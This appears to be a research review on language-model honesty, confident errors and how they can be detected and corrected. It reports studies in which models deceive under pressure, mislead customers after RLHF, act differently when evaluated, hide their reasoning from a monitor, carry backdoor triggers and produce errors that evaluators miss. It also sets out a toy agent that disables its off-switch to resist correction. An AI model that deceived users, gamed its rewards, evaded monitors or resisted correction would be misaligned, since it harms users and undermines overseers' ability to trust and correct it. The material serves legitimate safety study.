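The running example belongs in the second row, because the model gave "60" a higher probability than "30". Its stated 95% confidence is a separate question, because the same reply can be honest about the number of days but misleading about how certain that number is.

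The second and third rows need different corrections. In the second, the model needs information it lacks. In the third, it has the information, and training has to change what it reports. A reviewer who sees only "60 days" can't tell which correction is appropriate.

The MASK benchmark (Ren and colleagues, 2025) measures honesty and accuracy separately. One prompt pressures the model to make a false statement, for instance by giving it a role with something to hide. Neutral prompts then ask it about the same fact. The benchmark measures honesty by comparing the statement made under pressure with the neutral answer, and accuracy by comparing the neutral answer with a reference answer. Shi and colleagues recommend this separation for new benchmarks because a test that only counts false statements can't distinguish ignorance from dishonesty.

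Pressure alone can produce misleading answers. Asad and colleagues tested models on 334 MASK items with a general instruction, without asking for false answers. They had a second model check the reasoning and the answers for deception, and instructed it not to count ordinary errors. It flagged 27% of responses from Qwen3-32B as deceptive, 22% from GLM-4.7-Flash and 8% from GPT-OSS-20B.

### An index of indifference to truth

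Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, turned Frankfurt's idea into a number. For each statement they record *p*, the model's internal estimate that the statement is true, and whether the model claims that it is true. The Bullshit Index (BI) measures how little the claims depend on the estimates:

$$\mathrm{BI} = 1 - |r|, \qquad r = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sigma_p}\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

Here μ<sub>1</sub> is the mean estimate for statements the model marks as true, μ<sub>0</sub> is the mean for those it marks as false, σ<sub>p</sub> is the standard deviation of all the estimates, and *q* is the share of statements it marks as true. Since *r* is a correlation, it lies between −1 and 1.

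In the invented example below, four assistants have the same estimates about four product features but make different claims.

| Assistant | *p* = 0.9 | *p* = 0.7 | *p* = 0.3 | *p* = 0.1 | *r* | BI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere | true | true | false | false | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Overselling | true | true | true | false | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Indifferent | true | false | false | true | 0 | 1 |
| Inverted | false | false | true | true | −0.95 | 0.05 |

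The inverted assistant has the same low index as the sincere one because a systematic liar's claims also depend closely on its estimates. Only the sign of *r* differs. This follows Frankfurt's view that a liar is not indifferent to the truth.

A low index doesn't mean that a model's claims are correct, because the index also stays low when the model's estimates are wrong and its claims follow them. Liang and colleagues call such errors honest mistakes. The index is also undefined for a model that claims every statement is true, since μ<sub>0</sub> then doesn't exist. The most doubtful part of the index is *p*, which Liang and colleagues took from the probability of the first token of the model's reply to a multiple-choice question. Kim and Kang found that such probabilities can change considerably with the prompt.

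### What training for satisfaction did to the answers

Liang and colleagues used the index to study RLHF in a simulated shop, where an assistant advises a customer who wants a product with a certain feature, such as 5G support. In each of 1,200 scenarios, the researchers told the assistant that the cheapest of three products had the feature, that it lacked the feature, or that nothing was known about the feature. Another language model then classified what the assistant claimed. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8b as percentages of replies.

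| Assistant's information | RLHF | Claims it has the feature | Expresses uncertainty | Claims it lacks the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | before | 87.5 | 8.8 | 3.7 |
| Has the feature | after | 97.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Unknown | before | 20.9 | 62.3 | 16.8 |
| Unknown | after | 84.5 | 9.7 | 5.8 |
| Lacks the feature | before | 11.8 | 26.3 | 61.9 |
| Lacks the feature | after | 67.9 | 6.3 | 25.8 |

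When the assistant had no information about the feature, its rate of positive claims rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. Even when its information was negative, the rate rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The three situations were equally common in the test, so the share of replies that matched the assistant's information fell from 71% to 44%. A developer who looked only at products that had the feature would have seen an improvement.

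The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model became less committed to reporting the truth rather than much more confused about it. Its internal estimates changed less than its claims, and it added claims mostly where those estimates were low. Training seems to have made the model less honest, since many of its answers now differ from what it favours internally.

Users rated the model higher after training, and more than 80% of its responses received the top score. However, statements that were true but misleading did nearly twice as much damage to users' purchasing decisions as they had before training.

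The result does not show that RLHF always has this effect. The two models in the experiment had only 7 and 8 billion parameters, and the training rewarded customers' satisfaction before they could discover that the product lacked the feature. The scenarios also penalized an unwelcome truth as heavily as possible, because a cheap product with the right feature would please the customer most. On two broader sets of prompts, the forms of misleading language that the researchers tracked increased by only about 4% to 10%, compared with 27% to 58% in the shop scenarios.

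### The argument from the absence of resistance

The hopeful argument about unintended errors is that a system resists correction only if the correction would frustrate one of its aims. A model that produced "60 days" as a by-product of training has no aim that depends on tenants believing it, so by this argument it won't resist when the developers make "30 days" more likely.

An agent with a goal usually has a reason to protect it from changes, which is a serious obstacle to correction that is missing when errors are unintended. Developers currently correct many problems in training and patch rarer ones after release. According to Hudson, this works only because models accept the changes or cannot resist them. If a model had both the incentive and the ability to resist, better reviewers and better data might not be enough.

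Tests are also more informative when a model has no strategy. A strategic system could answer "30 days" whenever it recognised an evaluation and "60 days" when tenants asked. Shi and colleagues cite research in which frontier models changed their behaviour when they recognised that they were being evaluated. An unintended error doesn't disappear during a test, although it can depend on wording in ways that testers miss.

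The hopeful argument applies to honest mistakes even when the system making them has goals. The appeal-filing program from the earlier example has a goal, but learning the right deadline would help it reach that goal. The argument fails when the falsehood itself serves a goal, as with the landlords' assistant, which would be less able to achieve its goal if it learned to report the right deadline.

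Even where it holds, the argument removes only one obstacle. Someone still has to notice that "60 days" is wrong, and the lack of a motive can make this harder. An investigator who knows what a liar wants can guess which statements to check, but unintended errors require other clues, such as how rarely a fact appears in the training data. Reviewers still have to judge the answer, and the update still has to reach related mistakes. The model's lack of opposition makes none of this work easier. Shi and colleagues write that the harms of behavioural deception are "individually correctable", but correcting errors individually is slow when most of them are still unknown.

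Huan and colleagues showed in a small experiment that errors remain when lying stops. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct factual questions, such as what the capital of Australia is, and told it to lie. They then looked for attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text, whose removal made the model lie less often. Switching off 12 of its 1,024 heads reduced its false answers to roughly the rate seen when it was not told to lie, but no lower. The model was small and the intent came from the prompt, so the experiment is a poor guide to lies that arise without instruction. But it suggests that lies and honest errors can have separate causes within one model.

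A human expert who makes an honest mistake can help correct it. If a colleague shows a lawyer that a deadline is 30 days, not 60, she may remember where she read "60", recheck other deadlines from the same handbook and warn her clients, because she cares about the truth. According to both Hicks, Humphries and Slater and their critics, a language model has no such concern for a corrector to appeal to. Whether a training update also fixes related errors depends only on the training examples and how the model generalises from them.

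A model's agreement in conversation is a poor substitute. An assistant told that it is wrong may apologise and answer "30 days", but its parameters don't change, and the next tenant may still get "60". Sycophantic models also agree with users who are mistaken, so the same assistant might have accepted "90 days" as readily. Developers can partly make up for the missing concern with a procedure, such as having the system check the statute whenever a user disputes a deadline. This applies Fisher's guardrail to correction, and it depends on the system having the right statute.

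### Resistance without intent

The hopeful argument also assumes that only a system with aims can obstruct correction. This is doubtful, since bacteria become resistant to antibiotics without intending anything. The drug kills the susceptible ones and leaves the others to multiply.

Training can select errors in a similar way. Suppose a model gives 100 false answers, half in muddled prose and half in polished prose. Reviewers catch 40 of the 50 muddled errors but only 10 of the 50 polished ones, and training removes exactly those 50. Of the 50 errors that remain, 40 are polished. At the same detection rates, reviewers would catch 16 of them in the next round, or 32%, compared with 50% in the first. The model makes fewer errors, but they are harder to find, as if it had learned to hide them. These numbers are invented and don't show how often persuasive errors mislead raters.

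The shop experiment is a real case of the same kind. A salesperson who made positive claims about features she knew to be missing would be lying for an obvious reason. Rewarding the model for satisfied customers produced the same pattern, but the experiment provides no evidence that the model represented what the customer believed. Liang and colleagues speak of deception and attribute an "effective intent" to such systems, meaning the outcomes a system prioritises. This adequately describes what the behaviour tends towards, but it doesn't meet the three tests for strategic deception.

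Training against a monitor can have a similar result. Shi and colleagues cite work by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which developers used a monitor of the models' written reasoning as part of the training signal. The models learned to obscure their reasoning while still exploiting flaws in the reward. This is a serious obstacle to correcting the system, whether or not the model had a plan.

A model that errs without intent is not deliberately resisting correction, but the feedback used to correct it can still make later correction harder. This can happen when feedback rewards satisfying answers or penalises only the errors that reviewers notice. The remedy is then to change what the feedback rewards, and investigating the model's motives may help little.

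### Evidence that a falsehood was intended

The premise that the model cannot intend to mislead may be false for a given output, even if it is true for most confident errors. Shi and colleagues identify four sources of evidence, which would apply to the 60-day answer as follows.

- **Incentives:** testers vary who benefits from a late appeal and see whether the answer changes.
- **Reasoning:** they read the model's written reasoning for plans to mislead the tenant.
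- **Consistency:** they compare what the system says it will do with what it does, for example whether it sends the reminder it promised for day 30.
- **Internal signals:** they look for representations of the right answer, of the tenant's beliefs and of the advantage of misleading the tenant.

No single source of evidence is conclusive about intent. Liang and colleagues found that models made more unsupported claims when prompts included a conflict of interest between a user and an institution, about 26% more for GPT-4o-mini and 27% more for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This result shows sensitivity to incentives, but it could reflect a learned tendency to follow instructions. A mismatch between a model's internal estimates and its output isn't enough either, because models at the behavioural end of the spectrum can also encode a correct answer and state a false one. According to Shi and colleagues,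 a strategic system should also represent what the recipient believes and why misleading the recipient is useful.

Asad and colleagues tested a signal that is easier to obtain because it requires only a question to the model. After each answer, the model reported how likely the answer was to be correct (its belief) and how firmly it could defend the answer if challenged (its commitment). In deceptive answers, reported belief tended to fall further than commitment. Low reported belief was therefore a useful warning, with an AUROC of up to 0.99 for requested deception and up to 0.89 for unrequested deception. AUROC is the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen deceptive answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen non-deceptive one, so guessing gives 0.5.

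The method failed for some models trained to have a backdoor, a hidden rule that made them answer yes-or-no questions falsely whenever the prompt contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a morning timestamp. Some of them reported high belief in the false answers. So low reported belief in a false answer is evidence against an honest mistake, but high reported belief doesn't establish one. The 95% in the running example could come with either an honest mistake or a falsehood that someone had trained into the model.

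The assumption that a model's errors are unintended may become less reliable as models improve. According to Shi and colleagues, strategic deception requires goal-directed behaviour, awareness of the situation and the ability to reason about what others believe, and frontier models increasingly have these capabilities.

### Goals that accept updates

If a system does have aims, its developers could try to give it a goal that creates no incentive to resist. Hudson's "corrigibility transformation" does this in two steps. The agent first gets the option of rejecting any update at no cost. Its reward for an action then becomes the value that the original goal would predict if the agent rejected updates, whether or not it actually rejects them, plus a small bonus δ for accepting:

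$$R_C(s, a_i) = Q(s, a_0) + \delta \cdot \mathbf{1}[i = 1]$$

In this formula, *s* is the situation, *a* is the action, *i* is 1 if the agent accepts updates and 0 if it rejects them, and *Q* is the predicted long-term value under the original goal. The agent maximises only this immediate reward, so it gains nothing by protecting its goal for later.

Suppose finishing a task is worth 10, disabling the off-switch costs 1, δ is 0.1, and the human will ask the agent to stop.

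| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Do the task, reject updates | 10 | 10 |
| Do the task, accept updates | 0 | 10.1 |
| Disable the switch, reject updates | 9 | 9 |
| Disable the switch, accept updates | 9 | 9.1 |

Under the original goal, the agent's best option is to ignore the request. If it could not ignore the request, disabling the switch would be worthwhile. Under the transformed goal, the best option is to do the task and accept the update, so the agent stops when asked. Hudson proves that, under stated conditions, the transformation does not reduce performance as long as nobody requests an update.

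The guarantee requires developers to ensure that disabling the switch lowers the agent's reward, because otherwise the agent would be indifferent between disabling it and leaving it alone. The proof also covers only agents that optimise a specified reward, and Hudson's two experiments took place in gridworlds, which are small simulated environments. To apply the method to a language model, developers would need a way to give the model such a goal and to confirm that training had succeeded.

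## What the model's own uncertainty reveals about its errors

An error enters the correction loop only when a person or a tool identifies it. Reviewers can read only a small share of a model's answers, so researchers have developed automatic detectors that look for signs of error in the probability the model assigns to an answer, the agreement between its repeated answers, or its internal activations. Most of these detectors miss confident errors, including some on questions that the same model can answer correctly.

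### Probability and agreement

The detector that needs the least compute reduces the token probabilities of a single answer to one number, such as the probability of the first token, and flags the answer if that number falls below a threshold. A variant uses the gap between the two most probable tokens. In the running example, "60" has a probability of 0.45 and leads "30" by only 0.10, so either version would probably flag the answer, even though the lawyer sees a stated confidence of 95%. (Developers can also train a model to state calibrated confidence, but this needs a separate training signal.) Both versions of the detector rely on the model spreading its probability over several answers when it is likely to be wrong. Kim and Kang found that the result also depends on the prompt.

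Sampling agreement needs only the text of the answers. A tester asks the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and measures how often the answers agree. This assumes that invented details vary between samples while known facts stay the same. The safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tested on SimpleQA used this method with two samples, and it let through the errors on which both samples agreed.

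### Semantic entropy

Counting identical answers exaggerates disagreement, because "60 days", "sixty days" and "within 60 days of the decision" all mean the same thing. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures the spread of meanings instead. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) describes one way to compute it:

1. The model answers the question several times at a high temperature, a setting that makes its choice of tokens more random.
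2. A second model turns each answer into a vector that represents its meaning.
3. The program groups answers whose vectors are similar enough.
4. It adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group and computes the entropy of the totals.

Other versions decide whether two answers belong together by testing whether each implies the other. If *p<sub>k</sub>* is the share of the samples that have meaning *k*, a simple form of the measure is

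$$SE = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

The result is in nats, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. If nine of ten samples have one meaning and the tenth has another, the entropy is −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1, or 0.33. The table compares this with other possible results for the Harbour Leases Act.

| Ten samples | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| Five different periods, two samples each | 1.61 |
| "60 days" five times, "30 days" four times, "90 days" once | 0.94 |
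| "60 days" nine times, "30 days" once | 0.33 |
| "60 days" ten times | 0 |

The second row is close to what the probabilities in the running example would produce, and a detector with a reasonable threshold would flag it. The last row is a confident error, with all ten samples giving the same wrong answer, "60 days". Their entropy is 0, the same as for ten samples of the right answer, so the detector passes them. Drawing more samples would not help if the model almost always gives the same wrong answer.

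### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether an answer is right. Activations are the numbers that the model computes in its layers as it processes text. To train a probe, researchers run the model on questions with known answers, record the activations at one layer (often at the last token of the answer) and label each case as right or wrong. Logistic regression then finds a weight for each activation. If **h** is the list of activations, **w** the weights and *b* a constant, the probe's estimate that a new answer is right is

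$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} + b)}}$$

A trained probe works without a reviewer or repeated sampling, but someone has to label the answers used to train it. A few labels may be enough. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a probe on the small model Qwen2.5-3B distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.956 after training on 20 problems, and 0.953 after 100. The method assumes that right and wrong answers produce different activations, and that the difference is the same for new questions as for the training examples.

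A probe can catch errors that the model repeats in every sample. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models with up to 14 billion parameters on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.97 and did far better than semantic entropy. On ordinary factual questions, the two methods did about equally well. However, the probes scored right and wrong answers that the researchers had fed to the models, so the result is less informative about errors in text a model writes itself.

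A probe could also reach a high AUROC by detecting hard questions, on which errors are more common, rather than the errors themselves. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) tested this by comparing right and wrong answers to the same question, which holds difficulty constant. The probe still did better than chance but worse than it did overall, and counting how often each answer appeared among ten samples worked about as well. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that adding activations to token probabilities and features of the question raised the AUROC by only about 0.05. It also found a signal that separated right from wrong answers to the same question, but this signal tracked how late in the text the model stated its answer. A probe that mostly measures difficulty is still useful for choosing which answers a lawyer should review, but it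 is a weaker guide to whether "60 days" or "30 days" is right.

Long written reasoning may make the signal harder to read. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would succeed before it wrote its answer. With the open model GPT-OSS-20B at its high reasoning setting, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.64 in one test. A small neural network trained on the same activations reached 0.76, which suggests that some of the information was still there in a nonlinear form.

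### Certain errors on questions the model can answer

*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) showed that models make confident errors even on questions they usually answer correctly, so these errors don't come only from having learned something false. This limits how well detectors based on uncertainty can work. A follow-up, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), extended the experiments to more natural prompts and compared remedies. Both papers used short factual questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and versions of the open models Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2.

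*HACK* tested what a model knows by collecting six answers to each question, one generated by choosing the most probable token at each step and five by random sampling at a moderate temperature. It counted the model as knowing the answer if all six matched the reference answer, and as not knowing it if none did. The models knew the answers to about two thirds of the questions in TriviaQA and about a third of those in Natural Questions. *HACK* excluded the 3% to 5% of questions that fell in between.

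Both papers then asked the known questions again in a different context. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* used a child asking for help with a school project, and a story with deliberate typos about two students, Alice and Bob. *HACK* added ordinary requests for help and instructions to be accurate. The instructions to be accurate could also trigger errors. Llama-3.1-8B correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but changed its answer to the Arctic fox after an instruction to be truthful and "meticulously accurate". Across the models and prompts, 4% to 6% of known TriviaQA answers and 7% to 14% of known Natural Questions answers became wrong.

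Sorting errors this way assumes that six right answers indicate knowledge. *HACK* tested this assumption with steering, which means adding a fixed vector to the activations while the model runs. The vector was the difference between the average activations for right answers and for errors. It carries no information about the question, so it should repair an answer only if the model already holds the right one. On TriviaQA, steering repaired 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions and 5% to 7% of those on unknown ones. The gap supports the distinction, although steering left most errors of both kinds in place. The label "unknown" is less reliable than "known", because a model can encode a fact and still consistently fail to produce it.

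For each error on a known question, the researchers measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the first answer token, its lead over the next most probable token, and semantic entropy. They chose the threshold for "certain" that minimised the total number of certain errors and uncertain right answers. They also gave errors and right answers equal weight, which made the threshold stricter and certain errors harder to find.

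Even so, *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* found that models were certain of 10% to 40% of their wrong answers to questions they knew, and *HACK* found 9% to 43%. For Mistral-7B, with certainty measured by token probability, the *HACK* figures imply certain but wrong answers to a little under 1% of the questions it knew in TriviaQA and nearly 4% of those it knew in Natural Questions. Such errors are uncommon, but a lawyer who consults a model every day would encounter them.

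Chance does not explain confident errors well, because they recurred from one prompt to another much more often than randomly chosen errors did. For Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, the confident errors under two prompts overlapped by 41% on average, compared with 14% for random sets of errors of the same size. Post-training seems to make models more confident in their errors. About a fifth of the base Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of the instruction-tuned version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9. Increasing model size did not help either, since Gemma-2 with 27 billion parameters was about as confident in its errors as the version with 9 billion.

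The experiments used prompts designed to provoke the errors, and errors in everyday use may have other causes. They tested small models from 2024 that answered in a few words without reasoning first, so the rates may not apply to current systems.

### How existing safeguards fare

*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* tested safeguards that withhold an answer when the model seems uncertain. All of them missed a considerable share of the errors, and a method based on how much sampled answers vary did worst. This is partly because the researchers selected errors the model made with certainty, which a detector of uncertainty is unlikely to catch.

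The comparison in *HACK* is therefore more informative, because it includes methods that do not rely on uncertainty. Its CM-Score is the share of certain errors on known questions that a method prevents. If a model makes 50 such errors and a safeguard stops 20 of them, the score is 0.4. Averaged over six models, the results fell into a clear order:

- **Prompting** did worst. These methods asked the model to reflect on its answer or used a specially worded prompt to make it more accurate.
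- **Measures of uncertainty** did somewhat better, but their scores were much lower on certain errors than on errors in general.
- **A probe** that triggered abstention did better still, and certain errors lowered its performance only slightly.
- **A probe trained mostly on certain errors** did best, by 1 to 5 percentage points over existing methods.

The ordinary probe's stability matters more than the special probe's small gain, because it suggests that activations carry information about an error even when the output shows no doubt. A probe may also still work when the prompt's wording changes, since one trained on errors under one kind of prompt lost less than 5 percentage points under another.

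Another option is to compare the model's answers with those of a second model, which might contradict an error that the original repeats in all ten samples. In HACK, two models' errors overlapped very little on questions whose answers both had learned, with scores of 0.09 to 0.16 on a scale where 1 means identical sets. HACK did not test using a second model as a safeguard.

### Sorting errors by knowledge and certainty

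How to treat an error depends on whether the model holds the right answer and whether it is certain of the wrong one. *HACK* names the four combinations. The detectors and remedies in the table are inferred from what each method assumes, and experiments support only some of the pairings.

| Holds the right answer? | Certain? | Name in HACK | Suitable detector | Suitable remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
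| yes | no | hesitation | sampling agreement, semantic entropy | take the most common of several answers, or have the model check its work |
| yes | yes | certainty misalignment | a probe, or the same question in other words | steering, or training that makes the right answer hold in every wording |
| no | no | informed hedging | sampling agreement, semantic entropy | abstain or look up the answer |
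| no | yes | uninformed guess | comparison with an outside source | supply the missing fact |

Semantic entropy flags both kinds of uncertain error but does not distinguish between them. The distinction matters for the remedy because a vote among ten samples is pointless if the model has no information about the Act. An uninformed guess is the hardest case to detect from inside the model. The model may have memorised a false statement, in which case its activations may contain no sign that the answer is wrong. Somebody has to check the statute, or a user who knows the period has to supply it.

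Researchers can test whether a model knows an answer by rephrasing the question, which doesn't require access to activations. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) calls an error a semantic illusion if the model answers at least one equivalent version of the question correctly, and a confabulation if it answers every version wrongly without expressing uncertainty. But one right answer is weak evidence of knowledge. A model that guessed at random among five plausible appeal periods would get at least one of five rephrasings right 67% of the time. It would get six right in a row, as HACK requires, less than once in 10,000 attempts.

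The running example doesn't fit neatly into the table. The model's most probable answer is wrong, so it fails the test for knowledge, but "30 days" would usually be among the five random samples. HACK would set the question aside as a middle case. In practice, the high semantic entropy would flag it, and looking up the Act would be the safest remedy.

### A blind spot for the model's own text

If a model has the right answer, the simplest remedy would be for it to correct itself. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, found that models are much worse at correcting errors in their own replies than errors that appear to be someone else's.

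The experiment placed the same false statement in two positions. In one, the user asked for the sum of 1 and 1 and added that the answer was 3. The model replied that this was wrong and gave the correct sum. In the other, the user only asked the question, and Tsui inserted "The answer is 3" at the start of the model's reply. The model ended its reply without correcting the error. The benchmark contains 286 trivial tasks, 1,313 school mathematics problems with inserted reasoning errors, and 448 harder problems with errors from real model solutions.

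The blind spot is the relative loss in accuracy when the error moves from the user's message to the model's reply:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy when the error is in the model's reply}}{\text{accuracy when the error is in the user's message}}$$

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its success rate when an error is its own rather than the user's. If it reaches the right answer in 80% of cases when the user makes the error and in 20% when the error is its own, the blind spot is 75%. The average was 64.5% across 14 open models that do not write out long reasoning, compared with 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. The models could correct the same errors in a user's message, so a lack of knowledge cannot explain the gap.

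Tsui attributes it to the examples used in post-training. People who write or rate model answers prefer polished ones, so the examples rarely include a mistake followed by its correction. Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait", "But" and "However", in collections of training examples. The typical example contained none in five collections for ordinary assistants, while the medians in two large collections of reasoning examples were 30 and 170.

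Two interventions support this explanation. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 reasoning examples reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. The test problems were about mathematics, but more than 98% of the training examples were not, so the model had probably learned a habit of correcting errors rather than more mathematics. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without any training. Reasoning models, whose training includes many corrections, had little or no blind spot.

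The gap is probably smaller than 64.5% in practice, because Tsui inserted the errors. When the models later saw errors they had made themselves in a user's message, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. That range is a lower bound on the share they knew enough to correct, since they may have missed others for different reasons. Every benchmark item contained an error, so the results don't show how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a right answer.

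Given this finding, the lawyer could paste "the appeal period is 60 days" into a new conversation as somebody else's claim and ask whether it is right. This might expose an error if the model knows the correct period, but it would not help if the model never learned it.

### Whether probes work in new subjects

Probes are the most promising detectors of confident errors, so it matters whether a probe trained on one subject works in another. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) tested this for detectors that use a small set of individual neurons. Using five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, they trained a detector on each of six domains, including general knowledge, law and finance, and tested it on all six. The average AUROC was 0.783 within a domain but only 0.563 in a new one, little better than guessing. The domains also differed in the type of task, from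 trivia questions to finding security flaws in code, so the change of subject may not account for the whole drop.

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) trained probes to recognise questions that have no answer. The probes transferred well between two sets of mathematics problems (AUROC 0.77 to 0.97), but poorly between some sets whose questions were unanswerable for different reasons. The table gives the AUROC for probes on familiar and unfamiliar material.

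| Source | Material | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaddi and Vaddi | errors in six domains | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* | errors on school science questions; unfamiliar probe trained on mathematics | 0.63–0.69 | 0.54–0.55 |
| *Knowing When Not to Answer* | unanswerable questions, least successful transfer | 0.995 | 0.46–0.57 |
| Cho and colleagues | right and wrong answers | 0.80–0.97 | 0.39–0.66 |

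Training on several kinds of material helps considerably. When Cho and colleagues combined several datasets, the AUROC rose to between 0.73 and 0.91 for instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found a similar effect in Llama-3.3-70B. Its probes transferred among five types of true and false statement but failed to detect sycophantic lies, while a probe trained on all the types together did well on each. Results are more encouraging for the narrower task of detecting faulty requests to external software, where the probes in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) also worked on types of fault missing from their training data.

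A probe's threshold can fail in a new subject even if the probe still ranks answers well, because error rates differ. In *HalluScan* (2026), models were wrong on 93% of the scientific questions but on only 2.5% of the common-sense ones, and thresholds set on subjects with frequent errors were nearly useless on subjects with rare ones. Suppose a detector flags 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. Of the answers it flags, 99% are wrong when the error rate is 93%, but only 17% are wrong when the error rate is 2.5%, so reviewers would spend most of their time on answers that need no correction.

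Developers who want to use a probe on questions about tenancy law should therefore train it, or at least test it, on answers about tenancy law. Those answers need reliable labels, which have to come from the statutes or from people who know them.

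## What human judgement can and cannot detect

People who label answers for a probe or compare them for RLHF have to tell wrong answers from right ones. A rater working on questions about the Harbour Leases Act sees the question and the text of the model's answer. She seldom has a reference answer, because an expert would have to produce one first. If she has enough time and a copy of the Act, she can check whether the period is 60 days. Otherwise she has to judge the figure by how the answer reads.

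A reviewer will probably look for fluency, detail and an assured tone. These are reasonable signs of knowledge in a person, because someone who can explain a legal deadline in detail has usually read the statute. But a language model can write an equally detailed explanation of a deadline it has guessed. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which raters missed subtle errors and approved flawed answers that were assertive, long or sycophantic.

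RLHF makes answers more correct only to the extent that raters can recognise correctness. Experts without a time limit could judge more reliably, but they cost too much for large-scale training.

### What readers infer from an explanation

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people can tell from the text alone whether a model's answer is right. In their first experiment, 122 participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right without seeing the model's own probability for it. The table shows how well each set of estimates separated right answers from wrong ones, measured by AUROC.

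| Model | Questions | Model's own probability | Readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | short answer | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Readers did only slightly better than guessing when judging whether the models' answers were correct. The models' probabilities were a much better guide, so the explanations failed to convey information that the models had. Readers also tended to overestimate how accurate the models were. People who rated their own knowledge of a subject highly did no better than the others.

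These models are now old, but their internal signal was fairly typical. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviewed later work and found that AUROC mostly lies between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. Even with a signal of that quality, withholding doubtful answers also removes many correct ones. In one example from the review, cutting a model's error rate from 25% to 5% this way would remove more than half of its correct answers.

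A second experiment, with 179 participants, varied the wording and length of the explanations. People trusted an answer less when it began with "I am not sure". They trusted longer explanations more, although the extra text did not help them separate right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers that stated how sure the model was but gave no explanation.

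Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a remedy by keeping only the ratings for which the wording matched the model's internal probability. Readers' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. They could now see that an answer was doubtful, but they didn't know the right one. Across these experiments, when participants overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time on the same questions.

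Matching an answer's wording to the model's confidence can't help readers notice wrong answers to which the model gives a high probability, because those answers will be worded confidently.

### Errors that became harder to catch after training

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing, in what they describe as the first systematic study of the problem. They used two tasks where they could establish correctness independently.

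In the reading task, a model answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. The 35 evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which option was right. In the programming task, a model wrote a program to solve a problem, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could write tests and run the program. Evaluators earned more for correct decisions and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

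The researchers trained the reading model with two reward models. One imitated human verdicts on similar arguments, and the other imitated preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two models. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for the problem. This imitated evaluators in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

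| Task and reward | Evaluation errors, before RLHF | After | Wrong outputs approved, before RLHF | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the model's outputs after it was trained, although the outputs were barely more correct. With the first reward, they did worse than chance on the reading task. They had not become careless, since on the programming task they spent slightly longer on each program and wrote slightly more tests.

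Training had changed the outputs in ways that made errors harder for evaluators to catch. In the reading task, the model invented more plausible evidence and stopped contradicting itself halfway through an argument. Wrong programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on tests. These programs often passed all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, whereas wrong programs from before training had typically failed the first one. In one case, the trained model's program looked correct but passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the earlier model's program did not look correct but passed 58.3%.

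A probe did not make up for the evaluators' errors. Wen and colleagues adapted one that had an AUROC of up to 0.993 on programs from a model with a deliberately trained backdoor, but it did little better than chance on errors from the RLHF model. This suggests that a detector of intended sabotage can miss unintended errors. The probe had learned from a pair of statements about being a helpful AI rather than from labelled programming errors, so the result is weak evidence about probes trained on errors directly.

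### The dispute over the training setup

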